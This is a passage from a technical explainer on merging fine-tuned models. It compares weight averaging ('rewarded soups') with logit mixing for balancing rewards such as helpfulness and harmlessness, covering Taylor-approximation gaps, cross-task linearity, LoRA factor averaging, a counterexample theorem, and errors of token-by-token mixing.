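The two fine-tuned models in this example make identical predictions, so the KL divergence between them is zero, but averaging their weights changes the output. The KL penalty therefore can't guarantee that averaging will match mixing. It limits how far a model's predictions move from the reference model's, while the difference between averaging and mixing depends on how far the parameters move and how the layers interact. Rame and colleagues rely instead on the shared pre-trained model, which in their view keeps the weights from diverging during training.

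### From a gap in logits to a gap in loss

A difference in logits can make a model better or worse, depending on which answer is correct. Wortsman and colleagues therefore derived a formula for the difference in cross-entropy loss, which is minus the logarithm of the probability that a model gives the correct answer. In slightly simplified notation, it is

averaged model's loss − mixture's loss ≈ α(1 − α)/2 · (V − K)

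K is the curvature of the averaged model's loss as α changes. If the loss is convex between the two models, K is positive, which lowers the averaged model's loss relative to the mixture's.

V measures how much the two models disagree. For each input, the models' logits differ by some amount on every possible answer. V uses the variance of these differences, with each answer weighted by its probability under the averaged model. It is the average of this variance over all inputs, multiplied by s². The number s rescales the logits so that the averaged model's confidence matches its accuracy, and is unrelated to the KL penalty. Since a variance is never negative, V always counts in favour of mixing.

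The loss can curve along the line for two reasons. The logits may curve, or they may change linearly while the loss still curves because it is a nonlinear function of them. Mixing and averaging differ only when the logits curve. V estimates the part of K that would exist even if the logits changed linearly, so K − V isolates the part caused by curved logits.

V is small if the models nearly agree, or if the averaged model puts nearly all its probability on one token. In the earlier example about household cleaners, the helpful model gave "Bleach" 84% and "Sorry" 1%, and the harmless model gave the reverse. With s = 1, the variance would be about 10.8 if the averaged model gave "Bleach" and "Sorry" 27.5% each and "For" 45%. It would be about 1 if the averaged model gave "Bleach" 98% and the other two 1% each. Models trained for conflicting aims disagree most on prompts like this one, and an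 averaged model may well split its probability among several tokens there. However, the formula assumes the logits are roughly linear, so it is least reliable where the models are far apart.

The two-parameter network shows that the formula becomes inaccurate when d is large. Suppose the token with logit ab is correct. Both models give it the same logit, so V is zero. At d = 0.1, the averaged model's loss is 0.00062 lower than the mixture's, and the formula gives the same figure. At d = 3, the true difference is 0.0162, but the formula gives only 0.0043. The logits have constant curvature in both cases, so the error comes from treating the loss as linear in the logits over too large a gap.

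Wortsman and colleagues tested the formula on 21 pairs of image classifiers, all versions of ViT-B/32, a small variant of CLIP, which is a model that matches images with text. The pairs differed in learning rate (the size of the steps in training), how much the training images were altered, or random seed, and some paired a fine-tuned model with its starting point. For each pair, the researchers varied α from 0 to 1 in steps of 0.1 and measured loss and accuracy on ImageNet and five harder test sets.

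The formula's predictions correlated strongly with the true differences in both loss and error rate, and generally had the right sign, but only after the researchers excluded the highest of the three learning rates. Models trained at that rate had moved far from their starting point, so there was no theoretical reason to expect a good match. Without calibration (fixing s at 1), the predictions of error were much worse. The test supports the formula for models that are close together, but these were classifiers trained on one task with known correct answers. A language model trained on rewards has no single correct next token against which to measure loss.

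### Three claims that are easy to confuse

Researchers often support weight averaging by saying that fine-tuned models are "linearly connected". This can refer to any of three claims:

- No loss barrier: the averaged model performs about as well as the models it came from.
- Similar loss: the averaged model and the logit mixture perform about equally well over a whole test set.
- Similar predictions: the averaged model and the mixture give nearly the same probabilities for each input.

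In theory, logit mixing gives the best model for the weighted reward. A developer who wants to use weight averaging instead needs the two methods to give similar predictions, because otherwise this result does not carry over to the averaged model.

Similar loss is a much weaker finding than similar predictions, because errors in different directions can cancel over a test set. In the two-parameter network at d = 3, suppose the favoured token is correct 99.3% of the time. The averaged model is more confident than the mixture, so its loss is slightly lower when the favoured token is correct and much higher when it is not. The average losses are almost equal, at about 0.046, even though the two methods' probabilities for the competitor differ ninefold on every input. Similar accuracy is weaker still, because accuracy is unaffected by changes that leave the top answer the same.

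Testing for a loss barrier doesn't compare the averaged model with the mixture. Rame and colleagues doubled the length of training for news summaries and image captions, and found that the averaged models still gave good trade-offs between the rewards. They conclude that sharing a starting model is the only condition needed. The result is encouraging for rewarded soups, but the averaged models could earn those rewards with quite different predictions from the mixture's.

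The converse does hold for convex losses, such as cross-entropy. Zhou, Chen and colleagues (2024), in *On the Emergence of Cross-Task Linearity in Pretraining-Finetuning Paradigm*, prove that if two models have equal loss and averaging their parameters exactly averages their outputs, there is no loss barrier between them. This is because the loss of an averaged output is never above the average of the separate losses.

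A soup can make the same predictions as the logit mixture and still fail the stricter condition that Rame and colleagues set, under which no reward may fall below the weighted mean of its end values. This happens in the example with three possible answers when β is 1 and careful help earns only 0.8 on each reward. The helpful model's average helpfulness reward is then 1.56 and the harmless model's is 0.36, so their mean is 0.958. The exact logit mixture earns 0.942, so a soup that reproduced it perfectly would fail the condition, even though it would be the best possible model for the equally weighted rewards and the KL penalty. A soup can also meet the condition without resembling a logit mixture.

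### Evidence that fine-tuned models are nearly linear

The most direct evidence on whether the two methods give similar predictions comes from Zhou and colleagues, who looked inside the networks. They use the term cross-task linearity to mean that, at every layer, the averaged model's features approximately equal the weighted average of the two models' features. At the last layer, this means that averaging weights approximates mixing logits.

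The tests used models that shared a pre-trained starting point but were then trained on different tasks. They included small networks for rotated handwritten digits, larger image classifiers, and the text model T5. For each input, the tests compared the averaged model's features with the average of the separate models' features. The two feature vectors had almost the same direction and length. The separate models' features often differed clearly from each other, so the match was not just a result of comparing near-identical networks.

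In an experiment with a small image network, how nearly linear the features were depended strongly on pre-training. Longer pre-training made them more nearly linear, and so did fine-tuning data that resembled the pre-training data. The length of fine-tuning and the similarity between the two fine-tuning tasks had less effect. This suggests that models trained for different aims can still be nearly linear with respect to each other. However, the tasks used different images and did not teach two models to give opposite responses to the same input, which training for helpfulness and harmlessness sometimes does.

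Zhou and colleagues also prove that the gap is at most α(1 − α)/2 times the largest curvature times the squared distance between the models, plus higher-order terms. This bound is the same as the Taylor result, and they found that it correlated strongly with the gaps they measured. They left a full study of large language models to future work. Even where the features match closely, a small error can change which token ranks highest if two logits are nearly tied.

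A second line of evidence comes from task vectors, which are the differences between fine-tuned models' parameters and those of their starting model. Ilharco, Ribeiro and colleagues (2022), in *Editing Models with Task Arithmetic*, built models for several tasks by adding task vectors to the starting model. Adding half of each of two task vectors gives the ordinary average of the two fine-tuned models. For pairs of image tasks, the combined models kept on average 98.9% of the accuracy of the separate fine-tuned models. With eight tasks, the best combined model kept 91.2%.

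Those figures show that the combined models perform well, which supports the claim about loss barriers but not the one about predictions. Ilharco and colleagues also discuss the connection with ensembles, and they suggest that combining works because task vectors for different tasks are nearly orthogonal and so interfere little. The Taylor argument does not support treating orthogonality as a sign of a small gap. If two task vectors are orthogonal, the squared distance between the models is the sum of the vectors' squared lengths. The models are therefore further apart than if they had moved in similar directions, because any change they share drops out of δ.

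Their results on learning rates fit the Taylor argument better. Higher learning rates reduced accuracy more sharply for combined models than for the separate ones. In another test, the combined model's accuracy levelled off after a few hundred training steps, so developers may be able to stop early and keep the models' weights closer together.

### Nearly linear does not mean linear

If fine-tuning barely changed the parameters, we could replace the network with its first-order approximation around the starting model. The logits would then be linear in the parameters, so averaging weights would give the same result as mixing logits. Ortiz-Jimenez, Favero and Frossard tested this explanation on CLIP in *Task Arithmetic in the Tangent Space* (2023). They fine-tuned models on eight image tasks, added the task vectors together, and applied the sum to both the real network and its linear approximation.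 They also fine-tuned the linear approximation itself. The table gives average accuracy over the eight tasks.

| Combined model | ViT-B/32 | ViT-L/14 (larger) |
|---|---|---|
| Starting model, no task vectors | 48.4% | 64.4% |
| Ordinary fine-tuning | 71.4% | 85.1% |
| Ordinary fine-tuning, then linear approximation | 57.1% | 75.2% |
| Fine-tuning of the linear approximation | 76.5% | 88.5% |

The linear approximation lost much of the benefit of ordinary fine-tuning, so fine-tuning moved these models beyond the region around their starting point where that approximation holds. This is compatible with cross-task linearity. Averaging weights and mixing logits give nearly the same predictions as long as the logits change almost linearly between the fine-tuned models, even if they don't between the starting model and each fine-tuned one.

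In the two-parameter network, averaging weights can match averaging outputs even when the linear approximation around the starting point is badly wrong. Suppose fine-tuning moves the parameters from (1, 1) to (2, 2) in one run and to (2.2, 2) in another. The outputs are 4 and 4.4, while the linear approximation gives 3 and 3.2. Averaging the parameters gives 2.1 × 2 = 4.2, the same as averaging the outputs, because the models differ in only one layer.

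Fine-tuning the linear approximation directly gave the best combined models. It also ensures that averaging weights and mixing logits give the same predictions, because the outputs are then exactly linear in the parameters, however far the models move. Ortiz-Jimenez and colleagues report that such a model takes more computation to train and run than an ordinary one, though only by a constant factor. The advantage over ordinary fine-tuning was 5.1 percentage points for the smallest model and 3.4 for the largest. Their main experiments used image classifiers, so it is uncertain whether linearised language models would learn from rewards as well as ordinary ones do.

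None of these experiments measured the gap for language models trained on different rewards under a KL penalty. The closest evidence comes from tests of decoding-time realignment, in which averaging the parameters of a chat model and its reference model gave usable answers but lower scores than mixing their logits. Developers can measure the gap for their own models by running the averaged model and the mixture on the same texts and comparing their next-token probabilities. This takes one pass through each original model and one through the averaged model, with no further training.

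### Can learned coefficients close the gap?

In *Multi-Level Collaboration in Model Merging*, Li, Yu and Wang (2025) define each model's offset as its parameters minus the weighted mean of all the models' parameters. Their Proposition 1 states that the difference between merging the models and mixing their outputs is of second order if and only if the weighted offsets sum to zero.

This condition always holds, because the offsets are measured from the weighted mean and so their weighted sum is zero by definition. The proposition therefore only restates that the first-order terms cancel, and doesn't constrain the models or the weights. Whether the methods agree in practice depends on the size of the second-order term, which the proposition doesn't determine.

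The method they built on it, NeuLig, trains a very small network to choose the coefficients. The network takes all the models' outputs for an input and produces one set of coefficients for both merging and mixing. One part of its training objective rewards accurate mixtures, and another is meant to make merging agree with mixing. To save computation, the second part measures offsets from the unweighted mean. With this change, the condition no longer holds automatically, but equal weights still satisfy it exactly.

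Their own baseline shows that satisfying the condition is not enough. The table gives average accuracy for CLIP models fine-tuned on different image datasets.

| Models combined | Coefficients | Averaging weights | Mixing outputs |
|---|---|---|---|
| Five ViT-B/32 | Equal | 78.19% | 90.11% |
| Five ViT-B/32 | Learned by NeuLig | 95.44% | 95.46% |
| Seven ViT-B/32 | Equal | 61.44% | 88.64% |
| Seven ViT-B/32 | Learned by NeuLig | 95.43% | 95.43% |

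With equal coefficients, the weighted offsets sum to zero under either definition, yet averaging fell 12 percentage points behind mixing for five models and 27 points behind for seven. These models had been trained on separate tasks from a common starting point, so the second-order and higher terms can be large even when models share an origin.

The learned coefficients almost removed the difference between averaging and mixing, but they did so by favoring one model for each input, so the result is limited evidence about balancing objectives. Li and colleagues found that, for the ViT models, the small network usually gave most of the weight to the model trained on the input's dataset. When one model has nearly all the weight, averaging and mixing both give roughly that model's predictions. In the two-model formula, the factor α(1 − α)/2 falls from 0.125 at equal weights to about 0.01 when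 one model has 98% of the weight.

The same effect may explain why merging and mixing also gave nearly the same results with NeuLig for models trained from separate random starts, where ordinary averaging does little better than guessing. For two such models, NeuLig reached 82.17% with merging and 82.19% with mixing. The Taylor argument gives no reason to expect the two methods to agree for networks this far apart, unless one network has most of the weight.

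Choosing one specialist per input works well if each input belongs to a recognisable task. But a developer balancing helpfulness against harmlessness usually wants both models to influence the same answer. That calls for α closer to 1/2, where the factor α(1 − α)/2 is largest.

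## What makes the two methods give different answers?

Averaging weights and mixing logits give different answers when the models' parameters are far apart, or when the models compute similar functions with parameters that don't match. High learning rates, long training and opposed rewards can push parameters apart. Mismatches come from symmetries in the network and from averaging the two factors of a low-rank adapter separately. In some experiments, the averaged model beats the mixture.

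### How training pushes models apart

The learning rate used in fine-tuning clearly affects how much the two methods differ. Wortsman and colleagues fine-tuned 72 versions of the CLIP ViT-B/32 image classifier with randomly chosen settings, then combined random pairs both ways. At low learning rates, averaging weights and mixing logits gave similar accuracy, but neither did especially well. At moderate rates, both did well. At high rates, mixing logits was more accurate than averaging weights, though both did worse than at moderate rates.

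Keeping the models close therefore makes the two methods agree, but averaging two identical models gains nothing. Wortsman and colleagues measured how far an averaged model's accuracy exceeded the mean accuracy of the two models it was made from. This advantage tended to be larger when the two models' changes from the starting model were closer to perpendicular. A wider angle also puts the models further apart, so averaging tends to approximate mixing less well when it helps more.

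Opposed rewards can further widen the angle between the parameter changes from two training runs. If both changes are the same size, the squared distance between the models is four times as large when the changes point in opposite directions as when they have a cosine of 0.5. The gap between averaging and mixing could then be about four times as large, if the curvature stays the same.

The evidence on opposed rewards is indirect because it compares rewarded soups with retraining, not with logit mixing. Rame and colleagues trained image-captioning models on several automatic measures of how well a caption matches captions written by people. Training on one of them, METEOR, made the scores on the others worse. Across their captioning and image-generation experiments, they found that rewarded soups compared less well with retraining when the two rewards were less similar.

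Weight averaging still worked even when Rame and colleagues doubled the length of training. But they also cite Juneja and colleagues, who found cases in text classification where linear mode connectivity fails, so a shared starting model makes connectivity likely but doesn't guarantee it.

### Models that behave alike but don't average

Models with identical predictions can have different parameters, as in the two-parameter network, and their average can be much worse than either.

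Shi and colleagues give an example from attention, the part of a language model that controls how much each token draws on the others. An attention layer multiplies one token's features by a query matrix Q and another token's features by a key matrix K. The dot product of the two results is a score for how strongly the tokens interact. Reversing the signs of both Q and K leaves every score unchanged, because the two minus signs cancel.

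If a model is averaged with a copy of itself whose signs are reversed, and the copy's share is α, each matrix shrinks to 1 − 2α of its original size, so the scores shrink to (1 − 2α)² of theirs. With a 10% share for the copy, the scores fall to 64%. At 30% they fall to 16%, and at 50% they are zero, so the layer can no longer use the tokens' content to determine which ones matter.

Shi and colleagues tested this with two T5-Large models, one trained for relevance and the other for factuality. They combined the models at eleven settings of the preference weights. Averaging and logit mixing performed comparably with the original models. They then reversed the signs in the last two layers of one model, which left that model's answers unchanged but made averaging perform noticeably worse than logit mixing.

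The order of a network's hidden units is another symmetry. Kiss, Muntag and colleagues (2026), in *BUMP*, studied it with small image classifiers trained from separate random starts. In pairs of networks 16 times the standard width, they reordered one network's units to match the other's as closely as possible, then moved each network's weights 10% of the way towards its partner's. Accuracy rose by 0.18 percentage points on average with reordering and fell by 0.07 points without it. Networks of standard or double width still had a large loss barrier between them after reordering.

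Symmetries mainly cause problems when averaging models trained from different starting points. The T5 models shared a starting point, and averaging their weights did worse than mixing their outputs only after the models were deliberately altered.

### Why low-rank adapters need care

Low-rank adapters create a similar problem even when the models share an origin. An adapter leaves the original matrix W₀ fixed and adds a product BA, where B is tall and thin and A is short and wide. For a matrix with 4,096 rows and columns, an adapter of rank 16 has about 131,000 numbers to train instead of 16.8 million. Rame and colleagues used such adapters in their LLaMA experiments.

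A developer can average two adapters in two ways:

- Average the products: (1 − α)B₁A₁ + αB₂A₂
- Average the factors: ((1 − α)B₁ + αB₂)((1 − α)A₁ + αA₂)

Averaging the products gives the same result as averaging the full matrices. Averaging the factors doesn't, because multiplying out the brackets produces the cross terms B₁A₂ and B₂A₁. These pair one model's B with the other model's A, a combination that neither training run ever tried. At equal weights, each model's own product also counts for only a quarter instead of a half. The total discrepancy is

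averaged factors − averaged products = −α(1 − α)(B₁ − B₂)(A₁ − A₂)

In the smallest case, each factor is a single number. If one adapter has B = 2 and A = 1 and the other has B = 1 and A = 2, both products are 2, but averaging the factors gives 1.5 × 1.5 = 2.25. If the second adapter instead has B = −2 and A = −1, its product is still 2, but both averaged factors are zero, so the averaged model loses everything the two adapters learned.

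The discrepancy disappears if the adapters share either factor, so a developer could fix A at the same values in every run and train only B. If A is trained too, the discrepancy stays small as long as the A factors remain similar. Training usually starts with B at zero and A at random values, so starting every run with the same random A helps keep them similar.

Averaging the products can double the rank, so the result may not fit in an adapter of the original size. The developer can instead add it to W₀, or store it as a larger adapter that holds both originals side by side. Averaging the products removes the cross terms, but averaging weights still differs from mixing outputs because the logits depend non-linearly on the full matrices.

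### A proof that the best model can lie outside the averages

Even careful averaging has no general guarantee. Rewarded soups rest on the hypothesis that, for any preference weights, some average of the objective-specific models is the best model for the weighted reward. The coefficients of this average must be non-negative and sum to one. In their Theorem 2, Shi and colleagues prove that the hypothesis can fail under the KL penalty. Their proof uses a tiny network:

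1. A prompt has three possible answers. The reference model gives each a probability of one third, and β is 1. There are three rewards, each of which gives 1 to its own answer and 0 to the other two.
2. The best model for each reward has a logit of 1 for its own answer and 0 for the others.
3. The network has three hidden units, one for each answer. Each trained model sets two parameters to 1, one leading into its hidden unit and one leading out to its answer. The answer's logit is the product of the two.
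4. Averaging the models with coefficients λ₁, λ₂ and λ₃ multiplies both of a model's parameters by its coefficient. The averaged model's logits are therefore λ₁², λ₂² and λ₃².
5. With preference weights of 0, 1/3 and 2/3, the best model needs logits that rise in steps of 1/3, such as 0, 1/3 and 2/3. The coefficients would have to be the square roots of such numbers, which sum to at least 1.39. They must sum to 1, so no average works.

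Averaging shrinks each model's contribution once in each layer, so a coefficient of 2/3 leaves 4/9 of the original logit. Averaging undershoots in this network because each model relies on both layers, whereas it overshot in the two-parameter network described earlier because the two models had changed different layers.

The table compares the exact optimum, which logit mixing reaches, with the model that results from using the preference weights as coefficients.

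| Preference weight of the answer's reward | Logit mixing | Weight averaging |
|---|---|---|
| 0 | 23.0% | 27.2% |
| 1/3 | 32.1% | 30.4% |
| 2/3 | 44.8% | 42.4% |

The averaged model does only slightly worse than the optimum here. On the training objective, the optimum scores about 0.037 above the reference model, and the averaged model falls short of the optimum by about 0.005, so it achieves about 87% of the possible improvement. Choosing better coefficients reduces the shortfall only slightly, to about 0.004. With equal preference weights there is no shortfall, because both methods give each answer a probability of one third.

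In this example, the only problem is that the coefficients cannot sum to more than 1. Without that limit, coefficients of 0, 0.58 and 0.82 would reproduce the optimum exactly. But larger coefficients also move a model further from its starting point, so they are not a general remedy.

Theorem 2 therefore shows that averaging isn't guaranteed to be optimal. It uses one counterexample to disprove a claim about all networks, rewards and preference weights, which doesn't show how often averaging fails in real models or how badly. Rame and colleagues had themselves called the optimality of soups a working hypothesis. They prove approximate optimality only for a simplified setting, where each reward is a quadratic function of the parameters and the rewards' curvatures line up. They regard this setting as realistic when the models stay close together.

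The theorem also covers some penalties other than KL, but the reason is different. For these penalties, Shi and colleagues use a network whose logits are linear in its parameters, so averaging weights and mixing logits give exactly the same model. Both miss the optimum because these penalties require a different kind of mean, so bringing a soup closer to the logit mixture would not help.

### Which method does better when they differ?

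In theory, logit mixing is optimal for models trained perfectly with a KL penalty. Real models are trained imperfectly, and developers often test them on something other than the training objective, so either method can perform better.

Rame and colleagues made one comparison with models trained on different rewards. They combined two captioning models, one trained on BLEU1, which rewards precise wording, and the other on ROUGE, which rewards covering what people wrote. Mixing predictions scored higher than averaging weights. They considered the comparison unfair to averaging because mixing doubled the computation needed to produce each caption.

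Wortsman and colleagues got more mixed results with their 72 CLIP models. To build the greedy soup, they tried adding models from most to least accurate and kept each one only if it didn't lower the soup's accuracy on held-out images. The greedy ensemble combines logits instead of weights. They tested each combination on ImageNet, the source of the training images, and on five test sets of less familiar images, such as sketches.

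| Method | ImageNet | Less familiar images |
|---|---|---|
| Best single model | 80.38% | 47.83% |
| Averaging the weights of all models | 79.97% | 51.45% |
| Mixing the logits of all models | 81.19% | 50.77% |
| Greedy soup | 81.03% | 50.75% |
| Greedy ensemble | 81.90% | 49.44% |

Mixing logits did better than averaging weights on ImageNet but worse on less familiar images, whether the researchers used all the models or selected some. When they used all of them, mixing led by 1.2 percentage points on ImageNet and trailed by 0.7 points on the less familiar images. This matters for language models because users' requests often differ from the training prompts. But the classifiers all learned the same task, so the results don't show which method better balances conflicting aims on unfamiliar requests.

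### A case where averaging kept more of each skill

In a test of models with different skills, averaging kept more of those skills than logit mixing did. Khan, R and P (2026), in *Altair-Nidhogg*, used Laya, a model with 421 million parameters that answers multiple-choice questions in one pass and doesn't write text. They first fine-tuned it on a general set of examples. They then trained four specialists, each from the same released model, by adding one kind of example to the general set:

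- questions whose options had new or misleading names
- requests to a human resources department, sorted into 12 categories
- texts containing an instruction to choose a wrong answer
- texts padded with hundreds of irrelevant words

The table shows how much of the specialist's gain on each skill a combined model kept, averaged over the four skills, and the change in accuracy on 743 general questions. A model as good as the specialist keeps 100% of the gain, and one no better than the general fine-tune keeps 0%. All the combinations weight the four specialists equally except the most-confident method, which uses whichever specialist is most confident in its answer.

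| Method | Gain kept | Change in general accuracy |
|---|---|---|
| Averaging weights | 52% | +1.7 points |
| Logit mixing | 36% | +2.3 points |
| Probability averaging | 28% | +2.0 points |
| Most confident specialist | 54% | +2.4 points |
| One model trained on all the examples | 116% and 120% in two runs | +0.9 and +0.3 points |

The researchers also tried each kind of output mixing with the general fine-tune as a fifth member. Across all six versions, output mixing kept between 26% and 54% of the gains. Of these methods, only the one that chooses the most confident member matched weight averaging, and it had to run four or five models for every answer. Training one model on all the specialists' examples kept far more of the gains than any of these, since that model could learn from all of them.

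Khan and colleagues suggest that when only one specialist has a skill, the other models outweigh that specialist in the mixture. If three specialists confidently choose the wrong option and one chooses the right one, mixing their outputs usually gives the wrong answer. They did not test this explanation separately.

Averaging may avoid the problem because skills don't grow in proportion to the change in parameters. Khan and colleagues moved the general fine-tune halfway towards each specialist and measured how much of the specialist's gain it acquired. It acquired at least 75% of the gain for three of the four skills, and 33% for the fourth, resisting misleading instructions. A partial change to the parameters can therefore provide most of a skill, even when the other models would outvote a specialist with a partial vote. The skills also depended on the network's earlier layers. Copying only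 the last 6% of a specialist's parameters, which turn the network's features into a decision, transferred none of them. The two methods agree exactly when the models differ only in a final linear layer, but these models are far from that case.

The size of the change mattered too. Equal averaging adds a quarter of each specialist's change to the general fine-tune. Adding half of each change kept 75% of the gains and still raised general accuracy by 1.1 points, which fits the shrinkage in the proof of Theorem 2. However, the researchers chose this setting using the test questions, so 75% is probably too high. Adding each change in full kept only 42% of the gains and lowered general accuracy by 9.0 points.

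The distance between two models' weights was a poor guide to how differently the models behaved. The specialists were only slightly further from the general fine-tune than a second general fine-tune with a different random seed was. By comparing repeated runs, Khan and colleagues estimated that only about 3% of a specialist's squared change in weights came from its special training, and that the rest was random variation between runs.

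Averaging's lead over logit mixing is uncertain. Their 95% intervals overlap, running from 38% to 64% for averaging and from 21% to 49% for logit mixing. Replacing one specialist with one from another run of the same training changed the result for averaging by up to 8 percentage points. All the examples came from another language model.

The test also measures whether each skill is fully retained, not how well the aims are balanced. With equal preference weights, the best balance is the one with the highest average reward, even if some skills are partly lost. Training on all the examples showed that Laya's skills could coexist. When aims do conflict, a mixture that overrides one of the models may be correct under the preference weights.

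### How well each method's confidence matches its accuracy

The methods also differ in calibration, which is how well a model's stated confidence matches how often it is right. A common measure is expected calibration error, the typical gap between confidence and accuracy, so lower is better. Kiss and colleagues measured it for pairs of their image classifiers after 60 and 250 passes through the training data, and Khan and colleagues measured it for the Laya specialists.

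| Method | Image classifiers, 60 passes | Image classifiers, 250 passes | Laya |
|---|---|---|---|
| Individual models (mean) | 2.8% | 3.3% | 3.8% |
| Averaging weights | 1.4% | 3.1% | 2.6% |
| Logit mixing | 1.4% | 2.6% | 2.2% |
| Probability averaging | 2.0% | 1.5% | 1.5% |

All three methods improved on the individual models. Among the three, probability averaging had the lowest error and weight averaging the highest, both for the fully trained classifiers and for Laya. One likely reason is that averaging probabilities lowers confidence whenever the models disagree, which helps if they are overconfident. It can also lower confidence too much, which may explain why probability averaging did worst of the three after only 60 passes.

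Weight averaging helped the fully trained classifiers only a little, partly because Kiss and colleagues chose the averaging coefficient that gave the best accuracy on a separate set of images. Accuracy along the line between two networks generally peaked close to one of them, so the chosen average probably differed little from that single network.

For a developer balancing objectives, calibration matters less than getting the intended balance. Probability averaging had the best calibration in two of the three columns, but it isn't the right rule for models trained with a KL penalty. None of these tests used language models trained on rewards.

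### Combining both methods

If averaging weights only approximated mixing logits with less compute, adding it to a logit mixture should bring no benefit. Kiss and colleagues tested this with their image classifiers, first checking whether the two methods gave the same predictions. Moving the weights from one network towards the other brought the predictions only modestly closer to those of an equal logit mixture. Near the first network, the two methods also changed the logits in substantially different directions. A large gap is expected here because the networks were trained from separate random starts.

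They then combined the methods by averaging the weights of networks A and B to form a third network, and mixing its logits with B's. Like ordinary logit mixing, this requires two networks at run time.

| Method | Accuracy after 60 passes | Accuracy after 250 passes |
|---|---|---|
| Individual networks (mean) | 89.99% | 94.96% |
| Averaging weights | 91.27% | 95.16% |
| Logit mixing | 92.37% | 95.79% |
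| Both | 92.61% | 95.85% |

The combination was the most accurate at both stages, but it beat logit mixing by only 0.24 and 0.06 percentage points. Kiss and colleagues tuned two coefficients for the combination and only one for logit mixing. Setting the extra coefficient to zero gives ordinary logit mixing, so the combination could never do worse on the images used for tuning. But the gains carried over to separate test images, which suggests that averaging contributed something that mixing alone did not, though the contribution was very small for fully trained networks.

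## What goes wrong when outputs are mixed one token at a time?

The proof that logit mixing gives the best trade-off applies to the probabilities of whole answers, but real systems mix and rescale probabilities at every token. Mixing this way ignores how well the models will agree on the rest of the answer, so it too often starts answers that the models would finish in conflicting ways. Researchers can correct this error by generating several candidate answers, but doing so has improved some trade-offs only slightly and others not at all.

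### The factor that token-by-token mixing leaves out

The closed-form optimum is the response-level mixture, which is the weighted geometric mean of the models' probabilities for whole answers. Software instead computes the token-level mixture, which takes the same mean over only the next token and rescales it before moving on.

To compare the two, split an answer into its next token v and the continuation c that follows. Each model's probability for the answer is π_i(v) · π_i(c|v). The response-level mixture gives v the total probability of all answers that start with it, so

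p(v) ∝ π₁(v)^w₁ · … · π_N(v)^w_N · F(v)

F(v) = sum over all continuations c of π₁(c|v)^w₁ · … · π_N(c|v)^w_N

In *Metropolis-Hastings Dominates Importance Resampling for Policy Composition*, Kurennoy, Yarullin and Reid (2026) derive this formula and point out that the token-level mixture omits F(v). F(v) equals 1 if the models agree on the probability of every continuation, and it falls towards zero as their continuations diverge. If F is the same for every possible next token, rescaling removes it and the two mixtures agree. They also agree on the last token of an answer, because nothing follows it.

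Computing F exactly is infeasible because, with a vocabulary of 100,000 tokens and ten tokens left to generate, the sum has 10⁵⁰ terms.

### A two-token example

Suppose answers have two tokens, and two models with equal preference weights each start with A or B with equal probability. After A, both models give the two possible endings equal probability. After B, one model gives the two endings probabilities of 0.9 and 0.1, and the other gives them 0.1 and 0.9.

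| Answer | Model 1 | Model 2 | Response-level mixture | Token-level mixture |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| A, first ending | 0.25 | 0.25 | 0.3125 | 0.25 |
| A, second ending | 0.25 | 0.25 | 0.3125 | 0.25 |
| B, first ending | 0.45 | 0.05 | 0.1875 | 0.25 |
| B, second ending | 0.05 | 0.45 | 0.1875 | 0.25 |

F is 1 after A and 2 × √(0.9 × 0.1) = 0.6 after B, so the response-level mixture starts with A with probability 1/1.6 = 0.625. The token-level mixture uses only the next-token probabilities, which are equal for A and B in both models. It therefore starts with A with probability 0.5 and too often enters the branch where the models conflict.

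Starting with A is better when the two rewards are averaged. Suppose the reference model gives each answer 0.25 and β is 1. Ignoring constants, the models then imply that both A answers get 0 on each reward, while each B answer gets 0.59 on one reward and −1.61 on the other, for an average of −0.51. Neither model loses anything by starting with B, because it can then usually produce the ending that its own reward favours. A mixture's ending is scored on both rewards, so starting with B lowers its average. The token-level mixture here is identical to the reference model, so the training has had no effect on it, and it scores 0.032 less than the optimum on the training objective.

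Researchers encountered this problem in robot control before language models. In *Composing Entropic Policies using Divergence Correction*, Hunt, Barreto and colleagues (2018) studied a method that adds the scores two control policies give to each action. They call the method optimistic because it treats both policies' best results as achievable at the same time. To correct this, they train another function to predict how much the policies will diverge in future, and subtract its prediction from the sum. In principle this recovers the best policy for the combined reward, but the function becomes much harder to learn with more than two tasks.

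The error reverses direction when one model has a negative weight, as in decoding-time realignment with λ above 1. Let Model 1 be the trained model, Model 2 the reference model, and λ = 2. F is about 8.1 after B, so the response-level mixture starts with B 89% of the time, compared with 50% for the token-level mixture. In this case, a large difference from the reference model means there is reward to gain, which the token-level mixture does not account for. This may partly explain why the realigned models of Liu and colleagues assigned increasingly different probabilities from retrained ones as λ grew.

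The gap also shows up in ordinary text. Chan, Liu and colleagues (2026), in *Ensembling Language Models with Sequential Monte Carlo*, gave the small model GPT-2 two prompts, "My favorite physicist is" and "My favorite author is", and multiplied the probabilities to find people who are both. Compared with the response-level mixture, the token-level one gave too much probability to "a great guy" and too little to "Carl Sagan". The word "a" is a likely next token after either prompt, whatever comes later. Across 200 completions, GPT-2's own scores for a prompt that asked for a physicist and author correlated at 0.96 with the response-level scores but at only 0.09 with the token-level scores.

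### Continuing text that a model would not have written

A related problem is that every model in the mixture has to continue the same text. In the earlier example about household cleaners, the harmless model starts its answer with "Bleach" only 1% of the time, but the mixture does so 27.5% of the time. In those cases, the harmless model must predict what follows an opening it rarely produces.

A model may predict poorly after openings it would rarely write itself. Reinforcement learning usually trains a language model on its own answers, so its errors after rare openings are seldom corrected. The theory avoids this problem by assuming that each model is accurate on every possible answer. Hunt and colleagues addressed it by training each control policy on the experience of all the policies, so that its scores would also be reliable in situations it seldom reached.

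Sampling from the response-level mixture would not solve this problem. It uses the same conditional probabilities as the token-level mixture, so it inherits any errors in them.

### The greedy shortcut in multi-objective decoding

Shi and colleagues use a greedy search, which takes the best token at each step instead of comparing whole answers. They expect this to reduce performance only slightly, but their conclusion lists it as a limitation because decoding a distribution over whole answers one token at a time may make the results worse. They suggest that energy-based methods, which optimise a whole answer at once, could help.

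A small change to the two-token example shows how the greedy search can fail. Suppose both models start with A 40% of the time and B 60%. Under the KL rule, each A answer has a value of 0.4 × 0.5 = 0.2, and each B answer 0.6 × 0.3 = 0.18. The greedy search picks B and can no longer reach the higher-valued A answers. Keeping two partial answers instead of one would solve this case, but in a long answer the conflict may appear only after the search has dropped the better opening.

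### Correcting the mixture with several candidates

Software can't calculate F in advance, but it can measure disagreement as it writes. Before rescaling, the mixed probabilities of all the possible next tokens add up to some number z. This is 1 if the models agree exactly, and less if they don't. Multiplying the z values over a whole answer gives a weight ρ, and Kurennoy and colleagues show that

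response-level probability = token-level probability · ρ / constant

In the original two-token example, ρ is 1 for the A answers and 0.6 for the B answers. Multiplying the token-level probabilities, 0.5 each, by these values and rescaling the results to sum to 1 gives the correct probabilities of 0.625 and 0.375.

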